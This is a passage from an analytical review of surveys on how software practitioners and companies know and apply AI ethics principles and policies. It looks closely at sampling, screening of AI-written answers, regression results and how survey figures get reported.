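One respondent knew the fairness principle and disagreed with it. Using insurance as an example, they argued that it is counter-intuitive for programmers to ignore ethnicity if it predicts an outcome that is bad for business. This objection is a matter of attitude, as Deng and colleagues use the term, so more awareness training would do little for this person.

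Participants 1 to 26 include 12 of the 13 people listed under cost and 18 of the 19 listed under translating principles into practice, yet all the quotations in the findings come from participants with higher numbers. If the numbers follow the order of recruitment, the early group would include all 17 volunteers from social media, who may have had different experiences from the Prolific members and may have answered in a different format. The paper doesn't explain the pattern, so it is risky to treat cost as a typical complaint of all 100.

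### Later findings on the same questions

Employer rules and training still reach people unevenly. In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of 121 software professionals, eight said their organisation had no AI policy. Sixty-two found the policy very or extremely clear, and 21 found it slightly clear or not clear at all. Sixty-two had received formal employer training on responsible AI use, while 55 had received none. Responsible use of AI at work is a narrower subject than building ethical AI, though, so these figures don't show whether the training gap of 2022–23 has closed.

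Researchers have also examined what people mean when they say they know a principle. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) reports interviews with 26 practitioners about fairness, which participants at first tended to confuse with accuracy and robustness. Twelve went on to define it mainly by the quality of the data, ten by how the model behaves, and four in ethical and operational terms. All 26 could honestly have said in a survey that they were familiar with fairness, but if they were building a hiring tool, some would check whether the training data included enough older applicants, while others would compare selection rates.

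The Monash group has tried other ways to study and teach AI ethics. Its project page, *Enabling Ethical AI*, links to an interactive quiz in which people must choose an answer to a problem. Other researchers have surveyed larger groups, including one of 414 people in 2024, allowing comparisons between roles and regions for which a sample of 100 is too small.

Asking about particular tasks can also reveal more than asking about familiarity in general. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) cites a 2026 survey by Evans and Maris in which people's confidence varied by task, and they had particular trouble turning ethical requirements into design measures. An engineer may be very familiar with the idea that a person should oversee a hiring tool but not know who that should be, or whether they should step in before or after the software rejects someone.

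## A survey of 414 people across development roles and regions

For *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025), three researchers at the University of Maine, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries. They asked how familiar respondents were with nine ethical principles and a number of laws and governance initiatives, and what respondents and their employers did about the risks of AI. They collected the answers in August and September 2024 and released the paper a year later. A December 2025 revision, retitled *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, added a more elaborate statistical analysis.

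The invitation described the survey as one about AI practices and didn't mention ethics, so that people with a special interest in ethics would be no more likely than others to take part. Rani and colleagues posted their questionnaire about responsible AI without this safeguard.

### How 806 people became 414

The researchers recruited 450 people through Prolific and received 356 responses from public forums, including Reddit, LinkedIn, Kaggle and Hugging Face. Prolific participants had to work in a software-related industry, know common programming languages, use AI tools at least weekly and have more than two years' work experience. Prolific had no filter for job role, so respondents gave their roles in the questionnaire. Prolific participants earned an average of $12.58 an hour, while forum respondents could enter a raffle for one of four $25 gift cards.

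After the researchers excluded unfinished questionnaires and two people who hadn't given consent, 530 people remained. They then removed 12 who had finished in under three minutes, 25 whose answers duplicated someone else's, nine who had not written in English and 24 whose answers looked AI-generated. That should leave 460 people, but the final sample has 414, with 276 from Prolific and 138 from the forums. At least 33 of the 46 people unaccounted for came from Prolific. The paper mentions screening questions about AI development experience, which may explain the difference.

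| Role | All respondents | With AI development experience |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, architects and data scientists | 195 | 142 |
| AI managers and executives | 76 | 62 |
| Requirements analysts and product managers | 54 | 39 |
| Quality assurance and IT maintenance | 29 | 20 |
| AI researchers | 26 | 22 |
| Security and privacy experts | 19 | 13 |
| AI ethicists and legal staff | 5 | 3 |
| Other | 10 | 6 |

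The sample is large for this field, but some groups are tiny. Respondents are also unevenly spread across regions, with 201 in North America, 118 in Europe, 43 in Africa and only 16 in Asia.

The researchers put 307 people in a group with AI development experience and 107 in a group without it. But only about 42 people reported having no years of AI development experience, so the second group must include more than 60 who reported some. The paper describes that group's employers as not having adopted AI in development, so the split may reflect people's current workplaces as much as their past experience.

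### Spotting answers written by a chatbot

*Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) examined seven surveys and found a significantly higher share of AI-written answers after 2022 than before. The Maine team screened for such answers by looking for abnormally long ones, and for people whose answers were all similar in length, vocabulary and sentence structure. It removed nine people from Prolific and 15 from the forums as a result, about 3% and 8% of those who had finished.

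All 25 duplicates also came from the forums. A raffle on a public link gives people a reason to enter more than once. People usually distrust paid panels more, but Prolific at least vets its members.

Judging from the text alone whether AI wrote an answer is unreliable. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites an experiment in which people did only slightly better than chance at recognising AI-written text, and several studies in which automatic detectors performed badly. Readers and detectors can also disagree. In *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2025) identified 49 answers from two 2025 Prolific surveys as AI-written. A detector rated 38 as entirely AI-generated and seven as not AI-generated at all.

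Recording how people enter their answers seems to work better. Xu and Malkin tracked typing and pasting in a survey of 250 people in mid-2025. They suspected AI use among fewer than 10% of respondents on Prolific but more than 80% on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's rival panel. They couldn't confirm any individual case, but the difference is too large to be an artifact of their method.

So the Prolific part of the Maine sample is probably reasonably reliable, although the filter will have missed some people. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) describes another encouraging experiment, in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video check that only 17% of automated AI agents passed. That suggests a person was at the keyboard, but the person could still have pasted in a chatbot's answer. The forum part is harder to vouch for.

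Baldwin and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may also have removed real practitioners. A tester who writes English as a second language, for example, might well use a chatbot to tidy up honest answers.

### Principles are familiar, laws less so

Among the 307 people with AI development experience, 92.3% were familiar with data protection and privacy, 89.3% with transparency and explainability, and 88.0% with accountability. Familiarity was lowest for democracy and the rule of law, at 75.7%. People without such experience were less familiar with the principles, ranging from 81.2% for data protection and privacy to 58.0% for democracy and the rule of law.

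These figures count everyone who answered "somewhat familiar" or higher. In the survey by Pant and colleagues, 87% of respondents were familiar with AI ethics in general by the same measure, but 54% were by a stricter one. The 92.3% for privacy would presumably fall in a similar way under a stricter count.

The result for democracy suggests another reason for caution, since some respondents probably meant that they were familiar with democracy in general, rather than as a principle of AI ethics. Three quarters of the experienced group said they were at least somewhat familiar with it as such a principle, yet it is not a standard item on lists of AI ethics principles. A review of 36 influential AI ethics documents, which the paper cites, found eight recurring themes, and democracy was not among them. The survey's nine principles come from earlier work by Wörsdörfer, one of the three researchers.

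Governance initiatives leave less room for this because they are specific, named documents. The list included the EU's AI Act, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* and NIST's technical standards for AI. Between 58% and 62% of the experienced group were at least somewhat familiar with each initiative. The share in the other group was more than 25 percentage points lower, and 36 points lower for the NIST framework.

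On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated their familiarity with responsible AI principles at 3.88 on average, and with governance initiatives at 2.86. If 3 meant "somewhat familiar" and 4 meant "moderately familiar", as seems likely, the typical respondent felt moderately familiar with the principles and slightly less than somewhat familiar with the initiatives. The lower average is probably the better guide to what people have read, because developers can recognise "fairness" from everyday life but rarely come across a NIST standard by accident.

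A quarter of respondents said that governance initiatives had a negative impact on their work, 48% said they did not, and 15% were unsure. About two thirds expected regulation to have at least a somewhat positive effect on the future of technology in their field, although many critics of regulation thought it could slow innovation. This survey had separate questions about familiarity and impact, unlike the Swedish questionnaire.

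### How often people consider ethics

The researchers asked the experienced group how often they considered ethical principles in their work. About 24% answered "always", 45% "often", 10% "rarely" and 2% "never". Nearly all the rest gave an answer between "often" and "rarely".

How often people say they consider the principles depends heavily on what they count as considering one. Someone who always considers privacy but never fairness could truthfully answer "always". Security and privacy experts were the least familiar with most of the nine principles and, apart from privacy, made little use of them in development. Yet 91.7% of these experts (consistent with 11 out of 12 people) said they considered at least some principles at least occasionally.

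Requirements analysts had the lowest share, at 75%. Of 34 analysts, 19 said they always or often included ethics in requirements documents, which set out what a system must do, and eight said they rarely or never did. These omissions matter because a requirement left out of the document may never reach the developers. Twenty analysts thought ethics requirements improved a project's outcome and ten thought they hindered it.

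### What goes with familiarity

The revised paper uses regression to find out which respondents rated themselves as familiar with the principles. A regression estimates how much one rating tends to rise when another is a point higher and the other factors in the model are held equal. The researchers used a mixed-effects model, which gave each job role its own starting level, so that a general difference between, say, managers and testers wouldn't be mistaken for a link between two ratings.

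Each extra point of familiarity with governance initiatives was associated with an extra 0.419 points of familiarity with principles. Under the model, a developer who averages 4 for the initiatives has an expected rating for principles about 0.84 points higher than a developer with equally long experience who averages 2.

Each step up in years of experience (from one to two years up to two to five, for example) added only 0.074 points, which could easily be chance. When the model left out the initiatives, experience did predict familiarity, at 0.182 points per step, which put people with more than ten years in AI development about 0.55 points above those with one or two. Experienced people tend to know the initiatives better, and this accounts for most of their lead on principles. Experience is still a poor guide to an individual's familiarity, since it explained only about 6% of the variation.

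People who were more familiar with principles and initiatives also said they considered ethics more often. Each extra point of familiarity with principles was associated with 0.296 more points on the frequency scale, and each extra point for initiatives with 0.238 more. Experience made almost no difference. Differences between roles accounted for about 16% of the variation in frequency, but only 3% of the variation in familiarity with principles. People in different roles may know the principles equally well but face ethical questions more or less often in their work.

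Baldwin and colleagues conclude that knowledge of governance initiatives "drives ethical practice", but their results can't show this. Each person rated both knowledge and practice in one sitting, and someone who tends to choose high numbers will do so for both. Practice could also lead to knowledge. An engineer whose manager asks them to test a hiring tool's selection rates may then read up on the EU's AI Act. Or a compliance course might have both covered the law and made ethical reviews part of the job.

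A trial could distinguish between these possibilities. A company could teach a randomly chosen half of its engineers about the relevant laws, then use project records to check whether they raised ethical issues more often than the other half. If they did, the case for the paper's recommendation of targeted education would be much stronger.

The paper also reports that the links are the same across regions and levels of experience, but the statistics behind this look wrong. The researchers compared simpler models with larger ones that let the links differ, and three of the four comparisons have a negative test statistic. That shouldn't happen if the larger model contains the smaller one and both are fitted to the same answers. There may have been a mistake in the fitting or the reporting, so the claim is best left open until someone finds it.

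### Differences by role, employer and gender

The researchers compared groups using the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the respondents and checks whether some groups tend to rank higher than others. It produces a p-value, the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the groups were alike. A p-value below 0.05 usually counts as statistically significant. At that threshold, 16 independent tests would produce at least one false positive more than half the time even if the groups were alike, so the team applied a Bonferroni correction, dividing 0.05 by 16 to get a stricter threshold of 0.0031.

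These are the p-values for people with AI development experience:

| Grouping | Familiarity with principles | Familiarity with governance initiatives |
|---|---|---|
| Role | 0.1040 | 0.0008 (passes) |
| Region | 0.0102 | 0.0003 (passes) |
| Type of employer | 0.0463 | 0.3207 |
| Size of employer | 0.1412 | Below 0.0001 (passes) |
| Gender | 0.0003 (passes) | 0.0001 (passes) |

The team counted 16 hypotheses but tested ten of them in both experience groups, which makes 26 tests. A significance threshold based on 26 tests would be 0.0019, and the same five results would pass. None of the differences in the group without AI development experience passed, but that group had 107 people, so the tests could easily have missed real differences.

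Gender was the only characteristic with a reliable difference in familiarity with the principles. Women rated themselves higher than men on all nine, and were about 13% more likely to say they included ethics in their work. The paper cites a study by Olson and colleagues in which software workers from marginalised groups reported ethical concerns more often than others, although a quarter of them didn't feel able to step in. Perhaps people notice a risk sooner if they are more likely to suffer from it. But the test compared one characteristic at a time, so it can't rule out that women in this sample were more often in jobs or places where ratings were high regardless of gender.

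Managers rated themselves highest on both principles and initiatives. On principles, researchers and ethicists were close behind and security and privacy experts were generally last, but these differences aren't statistically significant even at the ordinary threshold. The security and privacy group had only 13 people, too few to conclude that security staff know little about ethics, and they rated themselves higher on privacy and harm prevention, the two principles closest to their work.

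The managers' lead on governance initiatives is more convincing. A plausible explanation is that managers routinely read summaries of new laws, whereas a tester may see only the test cases that someone else derived from them. Managers may also be more confident in general, or feel that they ought to know about such initiatives.

People at the smallest companies (one to five employees) and at those with more than 100 were the least familiar with both principles and initiatives, though only the difference for initiatives is statistically significant. Baldwin and colleagues suggest that large companies leave these matters to policy teams, while very small ones can't afford them. That is plausible, and it would mean that a large company could be prepared even if its engineers had low familiarity with both. However, the top size category ranges from firms of 101 people to multinationals and includes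 nearly half of the respondents. If policy teams are the reason, familiarity should be lower in a company of 20,000 than in one of 200, but this can't be checked because the survey puts both in the same category.

### Why Europeans rated themselves lower

On average, European respondents were the least familiar with every principle except privacy, where they matched the North Americans. This is surprising because Deng and colleagues describe "consistently higher awareness" in studies of European practitioners, who often attributed their familiarity with responsible AI to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

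The Maine researchers suggest that Europeans may be more cautious because of the EU's AI Act. One version of this idea is that living under detailed rules shows people how much there is to learn, so they hesitate to call themselves familiar with a principle. This doesn't fit the results, because Europeans have had the most practice with detailed rules on privacy, the one principle on which they didn't rate themselves lower.

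The two findings conflict less than they appear to. The European studies in the review were mostly interviews without a common scale, and almost anyone who talked to a researcher about the GDPR for an hour would sound aware of it. These studies show that European practitioners recognise the issues, but not that they would rate themselves higher than Americans would. Much of the awareness also concerned privacy and security. The review gives some wider examples, such as German interviewees who emphasised equity as well as privacy, but it offers less support for a European lead on principles such as accountability.

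The survey's evidence that Europeans are less familiar with responsible AI principles than North Americans is also weak. The regional differences in familiarity have a p-value of 0.0102, which doesn't meet the corrected significance threshold. The test compares all the regions at once, so even a significant result wouldn't establish that these two regions differ.

The regional differences in familiarity with governance initiatives are statistically significant, but the choice of initiatives probably raised the North Americans' average. Two of the items come from NIST, a US agency, and a developer in Lisbon has less reason to know them than one in Boston. Europeans were the most familiar with the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, just as the survey opened. People seem to know the rules of the place where they work, so an average across the whole list depends mostly on which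 regions' rules it includes.

Language may also have affected the answers. The survey was in English, a second language for most people in the EU, and some respondents may have reported less familiarity because they were less sure of the English terms than of the ideas.

Europeans also reported applying the principles of privacy and of democracy and the rule of law more than people elsewhere did. Among requirements analysts, 88.9% of Europeans named privacy as a top priority, compared with 66.7% of North Americans. These percentages would match eight of nine Europeans and ten of 15 North Americans, so they are only weak evidence. On balance, Europeans appear to know privacy and their own laws at least as well as North Americans do, but it is uncertain whether they know the other principles less well.

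### Guidelines, training and risk at work

Sixty managers reported what their companies did to promote AI ethics. Thirty-six said their company trained employees in AI ethics, and 36 said it had guidelines. Thirty-three said it had an ethics committee, 33 that it consulted outside experts, and 31 that it regularly audited its AI systems for ethics. These measures are more common than the Swedish interviews suggest, but managers have an interest in presenting their companies favourably, and "training" can mean anything from a course to a ten-minute video.

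When asked who had primary responsibility for making sure that teams followed the principles, 39 of 61 managers chose the AI development team and 39 chose upper management (they could choose more than one). Only 26 chose an ethics committee, so at least seven managers who had a committee didn't consider it primarily responsible.

Of the 61 managers, 35 rated their company extremely or moderately effective at integrating ethical principles into its products. Another 17 rated it somewhat effective, and eight rated it ineffective. The scale had three grades of effective, two of ineffective and no neutral point, which would have made undecided managers more likely to give a favourable answer.

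Managers who were more familiar with the principles tended to think their companies integrated them better, and analysts who were more familiar tended to put ethics into requirements more often. Neither link is statistically significant at the corrected threshold, though one of the paper's summaries presents both as findings. Developers who were more familiar with the principles tended to rate transparency as more important, and this link is significant. They may also be more confident in making ethical decisions, but that link is not significant at the corrected threshold.

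About 65% of 107 developers and 53% of the analysts said their companies assessed the ethical risks and impacts of their products. Asked to describe these assessments, one developer wrote only "Peer reviews", and another described the security team's regular software checks. Both can be useful, but neither would necessarily reveal, for example, that a hiring tool rejects too many older applicants.

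To reduce bias, 60% of developers evaluated their models' results and 49% included diverse training data. Only 28% used algorithms designed to account for bias, and assessments of ethical impact were also less common than the most common technical methods. Asked which resources would help them, 60% chose guidelines and best practices, and 55% chose working with ethicists and legal experts. Continuing education came last, at 39%. Developers apparently want something they can look up or someone they can ask, which fits the Swedish study's suggestion that engineers should learn the basics and know whom to consult.

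The survey also produced some evidence that familiarity doesn't go very deep. Although 92.3% of the experienced group were familiar with privacy, about 14% of those who answered a later question were unsure whether their AI systems used personal data for training or testing. They might work on a part of the system that doesn't handle the data, but someone responsible for privacy would need to know whether personal data was used.

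The researchers also asked people to describe in their own words the risks to each principle in their line of work and how they dealt with them. For fairness and justice, 41% of the experienced respondents wrote that there were no risks, and another 20% preferred not to say. Even for privacy, 27% reported none. The percentages seem to be based on about 50 answers per principle rather than on all 307 people, so they are imprecise. Some respondents may also have written "no risks" to save time, since the question came near the end of a long survey.

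People without AI development experience had rated themselves as less familiar with the principles, but they were often more likely to mention risks. For example, they were 34 percentage points more likely than the experienced group to mention bias and discrimination under fairness. This is partly because the researchers asked them only about risks, whereas the experienced group could write about remedies instead. Some developers may also have fixed the problems they knew of and had no risk to report. But a developer who says they are familiar with fairness and sees no way for an AI system to be unfair probably knows the term but not what to look for.

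## Surveys on whether companies have AI ethics policies

A company's rules can make up for some of what its engineers don't know. For example, if the rules require a selection-rate test before every release of a hiring tool, an engineer has to run it even if they see no way the tool could be unfair. Several surveys published between 2020 and 2024 covered companies' policies and practices. Their figures are now out of date, but newer surveys include similar questions, and the answers are just as hard to interpret.

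### 211 software companies, half of them building AI

*The Current State of Industrial Practice in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 249 people at 211 software companies, 106 of which developed AI systems. Of the companies, 111 were Finnish and 53 American. The researchers knew of no earlier survey that had asked companies about their AI ethics practice. They collected most of the answers face to face and bought the American ones from SurveyMonkey's paid panel.

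The questions covered transparency, predictability, accountability and responsibility, but not fairness. Some were about opinions, such as how important transparency is, and others were about what the company did or had experienced.

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fallback plan for unexpected system behaviour | 48% had one |
| Past problems from unexpected behaviour | 34% had had them |
| Misuse | 51% thought nobody could misuse their system |
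| Tracing decisions back to individuals | 43% said they could do this |
| Documentation | 43% of those who answered thought the legal minimum was enough, and 26% had little or none |
| Who is liable | 39% skipped the question or didn't know |
| Harm caused by the software | 49% of those who answered felt personally responsible |

The fallback plans covered systems that misbehave, not people who misuse them. The paper gives no figure for companies that planned for misuse, but the 51% who thought misuse impossible had no reason to plan for it. They were probably too confident, since an employer could misuse even a well-tested hiring tool, for example by basing every rejection solely on its ranking.

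Respondents thought transparency was important, but they mostly took it to mean that the development team, and to some extent the user, understands the system. Few considered transparency towards public authorities, and 19% answered "I don't know" when asked about it.

Answers to the survey's open questions made the researchers doubt some of the ratings. Many companies that said they could trace decisions back to individuals described working practices that didn't seem to allow it. The Swedish study by Rani and colleagues found a similar difference between ratings and interviews, but the two mostly came from different people.

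Vakkuri and colleagues planned to measure how far AI companies were ahead of other software companies in AI ethics, but the answers were so similar that they combined the two groups. They concluded that companies treated AI as just another feature and that published ethics guidelines had had little effect on practice. This is plausible, but the questions made a difference between the groups hard to find. The survey asked about measures any software company can have, such as fallback plans and documentation. It didn't ask about fairness, so an AI company whose one special measure was a fairness test would have looked like the others. A master's thesis by Kultanen (2020), one of the paper's co-authors, offers more direct support. *Current state of practice on AI ethics implementation in the industry* drew on interviews and a large industry survey and found that professionals used no tools or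 methods to implement AI ethics.

### Ethics, or policies, at 77% of organisations

For *AI Ethics* (2022), Khan, Akbar and colleagues surveyed 99 practitioners and lawmakers from 20 countries between September 2021 and April 2022. They count lawyers as "lawmakers", and law practitioners made up 29% of the sample. The journal version (Khan, Akbar and colleagues, 2023) describes the respondents as "randomly selected", but this was a convenience sample, found through industry contacts, law forums and social media. The questionnaire was offered in Chinese as well as English, which is rare in this literature.

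Of the respondents, 77% said their organisation considered ethical aspects in AI processes or developed policies for AI projects, 12% said it did not, and 10% were unsure. The lawyers can't account for the high figure, because even if all of them said yes, about two thirds of the other respondents must have done so too. The wording of the question probably contributed more, because respondents could say yes whether their company had an ethics board or a team had discussed bias in a single meeting and written nothing down.

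The researchers then asked about 21 principles and 15 obstacles from their earlier literature review. Respondents most often agreed that transparency (77.8%), accountability (71.7%) and privacy (69.7%) were important. The obstacles they named most often were a lack of ethical knowledge (81.8%), the absence of legal frameworks (69.7%) and the absence of monitoring bodies (68.7%). At least 58 of the 99 respondents must have both said their own organisation had ethics or policies and named lack of knowledge as an obstacle. They may have been thinking of other organisations when they named it, but a company can also adopt a policy that its staff don't know how to carry out.

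Respondents also rated how severely some of the obstacles affected particular principles. For accountability and fairness, 82% expected major or catastrophic effects from "extra constraints", which include pressures that a written policy doesn't remove, such as office politics and interference by management.

Practitioners and lawmakers ranked the principles in much the same order and agreed somewhat less about the obstacles. Khan and colleagues point out two differences:

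- Lawmakers ranked fairness fifth among the principles, while practitioners ranked it seventh. The researchers suggest that practitioners may not know how to interpret fairness technically.
- Practitioners ranked the absence of monitoring bodies second among the obstacles, while lawmakers ranked it fifth.

Neither difference is convincing. The practitioners' votes were so close that two more votes would have put fairness fifth on their list as well. Only three obstacles got more votes from lawmakers than the absence of monitoring bodies, which would make it fourth.

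The group sizes are also in doubt. The tables list 29 lawmakers and 52 practitioners, which leaves 18 of the 99 respondents unaccounted for. They also show that 25 lawmakers and all 52 practitioners supported transparency, the most popular principle. Those 77 people already make up the 77.8% of respondents that the paper reports, so none of the missing 18 could have supported it. It seems more likely that there were 70 practitioners, 52 of whom supported transparency. That would change the comparison on fairness, which 72% of lawmakers and 39 practitioners supported. Those 39 would be 75% of 52 practitioners but only 56% of 70.

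### Importance, fit and implementation

A single question about policies can't show which principles a company acts on. For *Responsible AI Principles* (2024), Akbarighatar, Pappas and colleagues asked 82 AI experts to rate how important principles are, how well they align with the organisation, and how far it has implemented them. An expert could therefore rate fairness as very important but report that their employer had done little to implement it.

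The experts rated privacy, security, reliability and safety as most important, followed by benevolence and non-maleficence (avoiding harm), then transparency, fairness and inclusiveness. Principles they rated as more important generally also did better on alignment and implementation. This may be because organisations put their effort into what they consider important, or because people come to think of whatever their employer already does as important. Akbarighatar and colleagues suggest that some principles lag because expertise is uneven, resources are limited and written principles are hard to turn into algorithms.

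Transparency came first in the survey by Khan and colleagues but was among the lower priorities in this one. The two surveys had different samples and questions. Khan and colleagues asked whether a principle was significant for AI ethics, and hardly anyone would deny that transparency is. Ratings of what matters within an organisation may be closer to what it spends money on, but they also depend on whom researchers ask. In a follow-up survey, *Responsible AI in Action* (2025), Akbarighatar, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou found that senior managers and AI developers had different views.

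### What a "yes" establishes

People who say their company has an AI ethics policy could mean that the policy exists, that staff know about it, or that it changes how they work. Suppose a company that makes hiring tools requires a selection-rate test before any ranking model goes live. The policy exists if the company has formally adopted it, which the legal department could easily confirm. Staff know the policy if the engineers can say what it requires. It changes how they work if they run the test when they otherwise wouldn't have, and a bad result delays the release.

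The share of companies with an AI ethics policy may be higher or lower than the share with good practice. A policy can exist for years without anyone on the engineering team reading it, though it can still change their work if the company's release software automatically runs the tests the policy requires and blocks any model that fails. A company of ten might also test every model without having a written policy.

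An employee's "yes" shows only that they believe their company has something that fits the question, which could even be a general code of conduct that never mentions AI. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) is an interview study at eight technology companies. Some had well-defined principles, compliance standards and workflows, while others were making their first attempt at full-time AI ethics work. Employees at all of them could reasonably have answered yes to Khan and colleagues' survey question.

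Respondents who answer "no" when asked whether their company has an AI ethics policy may have missed the announcement of one. An "unsure" answer shows that the respondent doesn't know, but it is almost no evidence of whether a policy exists.

Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by comparing companies with a fixed list, so that respondents don't decide for themselves what counts. In 2022, Vakkuri and others compared the practices of 39 companies working with AI against the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. They found gaps that a yes-or-no question about ethics would probably have missed. According to Khan and colleagues' summary, most companies neglected the societal and environmental requirements and saw their customers as the only stakeholders.

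### How "no" became "unsure"

*State of Ethics and Trust in Technology* (2023), a survey of more than 1,700 business and technical professionals by the consultancy Deloitte, found that 56% either said their company had no ethical principles for generative AI or were unsure whether it had any. This widely reported figure combines the two answers.

The survey would produce a figure of 56% if every company had such principles but only 44% of staff had heard of them. It would produce the same figure if 44% of respondents worked for companies with principles and knew it, and the rest worked for companies with none. Companies would need to communicate better in the first case and write principles in the second, but the combined figure can't show which problem is more common.

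Some accounts of the survey described people who had answered "no" as unsure. In a press release, *Many Executives Uncertain if Their Organizations Have Ethical Standards for Generative AI* (2023), Deloitte wrote that 56% "don't know or are unsure". On the news site TechRepublic, Shein (2023) wrote that 56% didn't know whether they had ethical standards. FM magazine's *Employees ‘unsure’ of company ethics guidelines for AI* correctly explained that the figure included companies without guidance, but its headline mentioned only the unsure.

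A year later, for *State of Ethics and Trust in Technology* (2024), Deloitte asked 1,848 people whether their company had defined ethical standards for developing emerging technologies, and charted each answer separately. Of these people, 47% said yes, while apparently 39% said no and 14% were unsure. If the 2023 answers split similarly, most of the 56% believed that their company had no principles, contrary to the press release. But the two questions differ, so this is only a guess.

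Deloitte takes the "unsure" answers as a sign that companies communicate their standards poorly. That may be true of developers, but the sample also included people who only use the technology and have little reason to know the standards for developing it. In the press release for the 2024 survey, *Concerns Around Ethical Risks of Generative AI Remain High Amid Increased Adoption* (2024), Deloitte reported that 80% of respondents had to complete training in technology ethics. At least a third of the sample therefore had compulsory training but didn't say that their company had defined standards. Perhaps the training covered using technology rather than developing it, or people finished it without learning of any standards.

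Deloitte's 2023 and 2024 figures on principles for generative AI are not directly comparable, because the question changed. The 2023 result implies that up to 44% of respondents' organisations had such principles, while 27% of respondents said theirs did in 2024. The 2024 survey asked about "specific and distinct" principles for generative AI, and had a separate "no" option for companies that covered it under their general AI principles. A company could therefore have moved from "yes" to "no" without changing its policy.

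### Policies have spread since 2024

ISACA, a professional association for people in IT audit, security and related fields, has asked about AI policies every year since 2024. Its respondents should know more about company policy than most employees do.

| Year | Organisations with an AI policy, according to respondents |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 15% |
| 2025 | 28% with a formal, comprehensive policy |
| 2026 | 38% with a formal, comprehensive policy, and another 30% with a limited one |

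The 2024 figure comes from ISACA's *The AI Reality*, which described it as the share with AI policies. A year later, ISACA treated it as the share with formal, comprehensive ones. This difference in wording doesn't affect the increase from 2025 to 2026. Each of the last two polls shows a rise of at least ten percentage points. In 2026, a quarter of respondents still reported no active policy.

These AI policies are not necessarily ethics policies. Many may do little more than list which chatbots staff can use and what data to keep out of them. Such rules could help protect privacy, but they wouldn't help an engineer decide whether a hiring tool treats older applicants fairly. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), only 11% of respondents strongly agreed that organisations pay enough attention to ethical standards when they implement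 AI.

Knowledge of procedures also seems patchy, even among these specialists. In the same poll, 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system when something goes wrong. Ordinary employees may know much less. Kemp (2026), in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, reports that one in five US employees in a Gallup survey were unsure whether their organisation had integrated AI tools at all, so they are unlikely to know whether it has a policy on those tools.

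Public records offer evidence that doesn't depend on what employees have heard. UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in practice*, published in March 2026, found that 44% of about 3,000 companies reported having an AI strategy, but only one in ten had publicly committed to following an AI governance framework. According to Thomson Reuters, 72% of the companies conducted no AI impact assessments, and fewer than one in ten assessed ethics or human rights.

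These figures probably understate what companies do. The data came from public disclosures and companies' survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, so a company that assesses its hiring tool but keeps the results private could easily count as one that does nothing. Disclosure can also change much faster than practice. Fowler reports in *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* that AI disclosure among large US companies in the S&P 500 rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Some of that increase must reflect new AI projects and policies, but investors had also started asking about AI, and adding a paragraph to an annual report takes less work than changing how engineers test a model.

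## What company leaders report about readiness

Executives should know more than most employees about their company's AI policies, budgets and plans, and they are accountable for them. But when they tell researchers how ready the company is, they are rating their own decisions, and the researchers often work for a firm that sells advice on the subject.

### A maturity model with two scores

Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024), a team from Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture, surveyed 1,000 organisations in February and March 2024 for *Responsible AI in the Global Context*. Respondents were board members, chief officers and directors of AI engineering at organisations with annual revenue of at least $500 million, in 19 or 20 industries (the paper gives both numbers). The questionnaire ended early for anyone with no insight into how their organisation made decisions about responsible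 AI. This excluded people who would have had to guess, but kept people who were rating a strategy they had set themselves.

A maturity model sorts organisations into levels by how developed their practices are. This one has five levels, from "initial" to "optimized", and gives each organisation two scores out of 100. The organisational score covers structures and processes, such as governance, risk management, training and board support. The operational score covers specific measures applied to AI systems, such as logging a model's outputs or comparing its performance across demographic groups.

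The two scores reward progress very differently, as one item from each shows:

| Step | Organisational item: risk management | Points | Operational item: comparing performance across groups | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No framework | 0 | Not applied | 0 |
| 2 | A general framework, not specific to AI | 25 | Under assessment, not yet in use | 0 |
| 3 | Existing processes checked against the main AI risks | 50 | Used ad hoc | 0 |
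| 4 | An AI-specific framework defined or rolling out | 75 | Rolling out to all relevant systems | 0 |
| 5 | Framework fully in operation, with resources to keep it current | 100 | Required for all relevant systems | 100 |

Suppose a company that makes hiring tools is halfway through introducing both an AI risk framework and selection-rate tests for all its ranking models. It gets 75 points for the framework and none for the tests.

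The researchers averaged each organisation's points separately for organisational and operational items. On the organisational items, most organisations reached the fourth level, "managed", and 9% reached the top level. The paper's regression results imply an average organisational score of about 70. The average operational score was only about 35, with 7% of organisations scoring 0 and 0.8% reaching the top level.

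Reuel and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between planning and execution, and that organisations may look better prepared than they are. They are probably right, but the scoring exaggerates the gap. An operational score is the percentage of relevant measures that an organisation requires everywhere, so the average organisation required about a third of them. An organisational score isn't a percentage, so the difference between the two scores has no clear meaning. The labels can also mislead. An organisation that required a third of the measures everywhere and was rolling out all the rest would be placed in the second level, for organisations with "only limited or no formal mitigation measures in place".

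The paper also stresses that no organisation reached the top level on both scores. But only about 90 reached it on one score and eight on the other, so if the two scores were unrelated, fewer than one organisation in 1,000 would be expected to reach it on both.

Some gap would probably remain under a fairer scoring, such as one that gave operational answers the same 25-point steps. According to their leaders, typical organisations had nearly completed a comprehensive system of AI governance but required only about a third of the measures against risks they had called relevant. About 52% had a multidisciplinary responsible AI team and 45.5% had an AI ethics board or something similar, but neither guarantees that anyone tests a model. However, some companies may reasonably do without certain listed measures, such as carbon impact statements and third-party audits, and the researchers acknowledge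 that some questions had no "not applicable" option.

### Risks that leaders did not select

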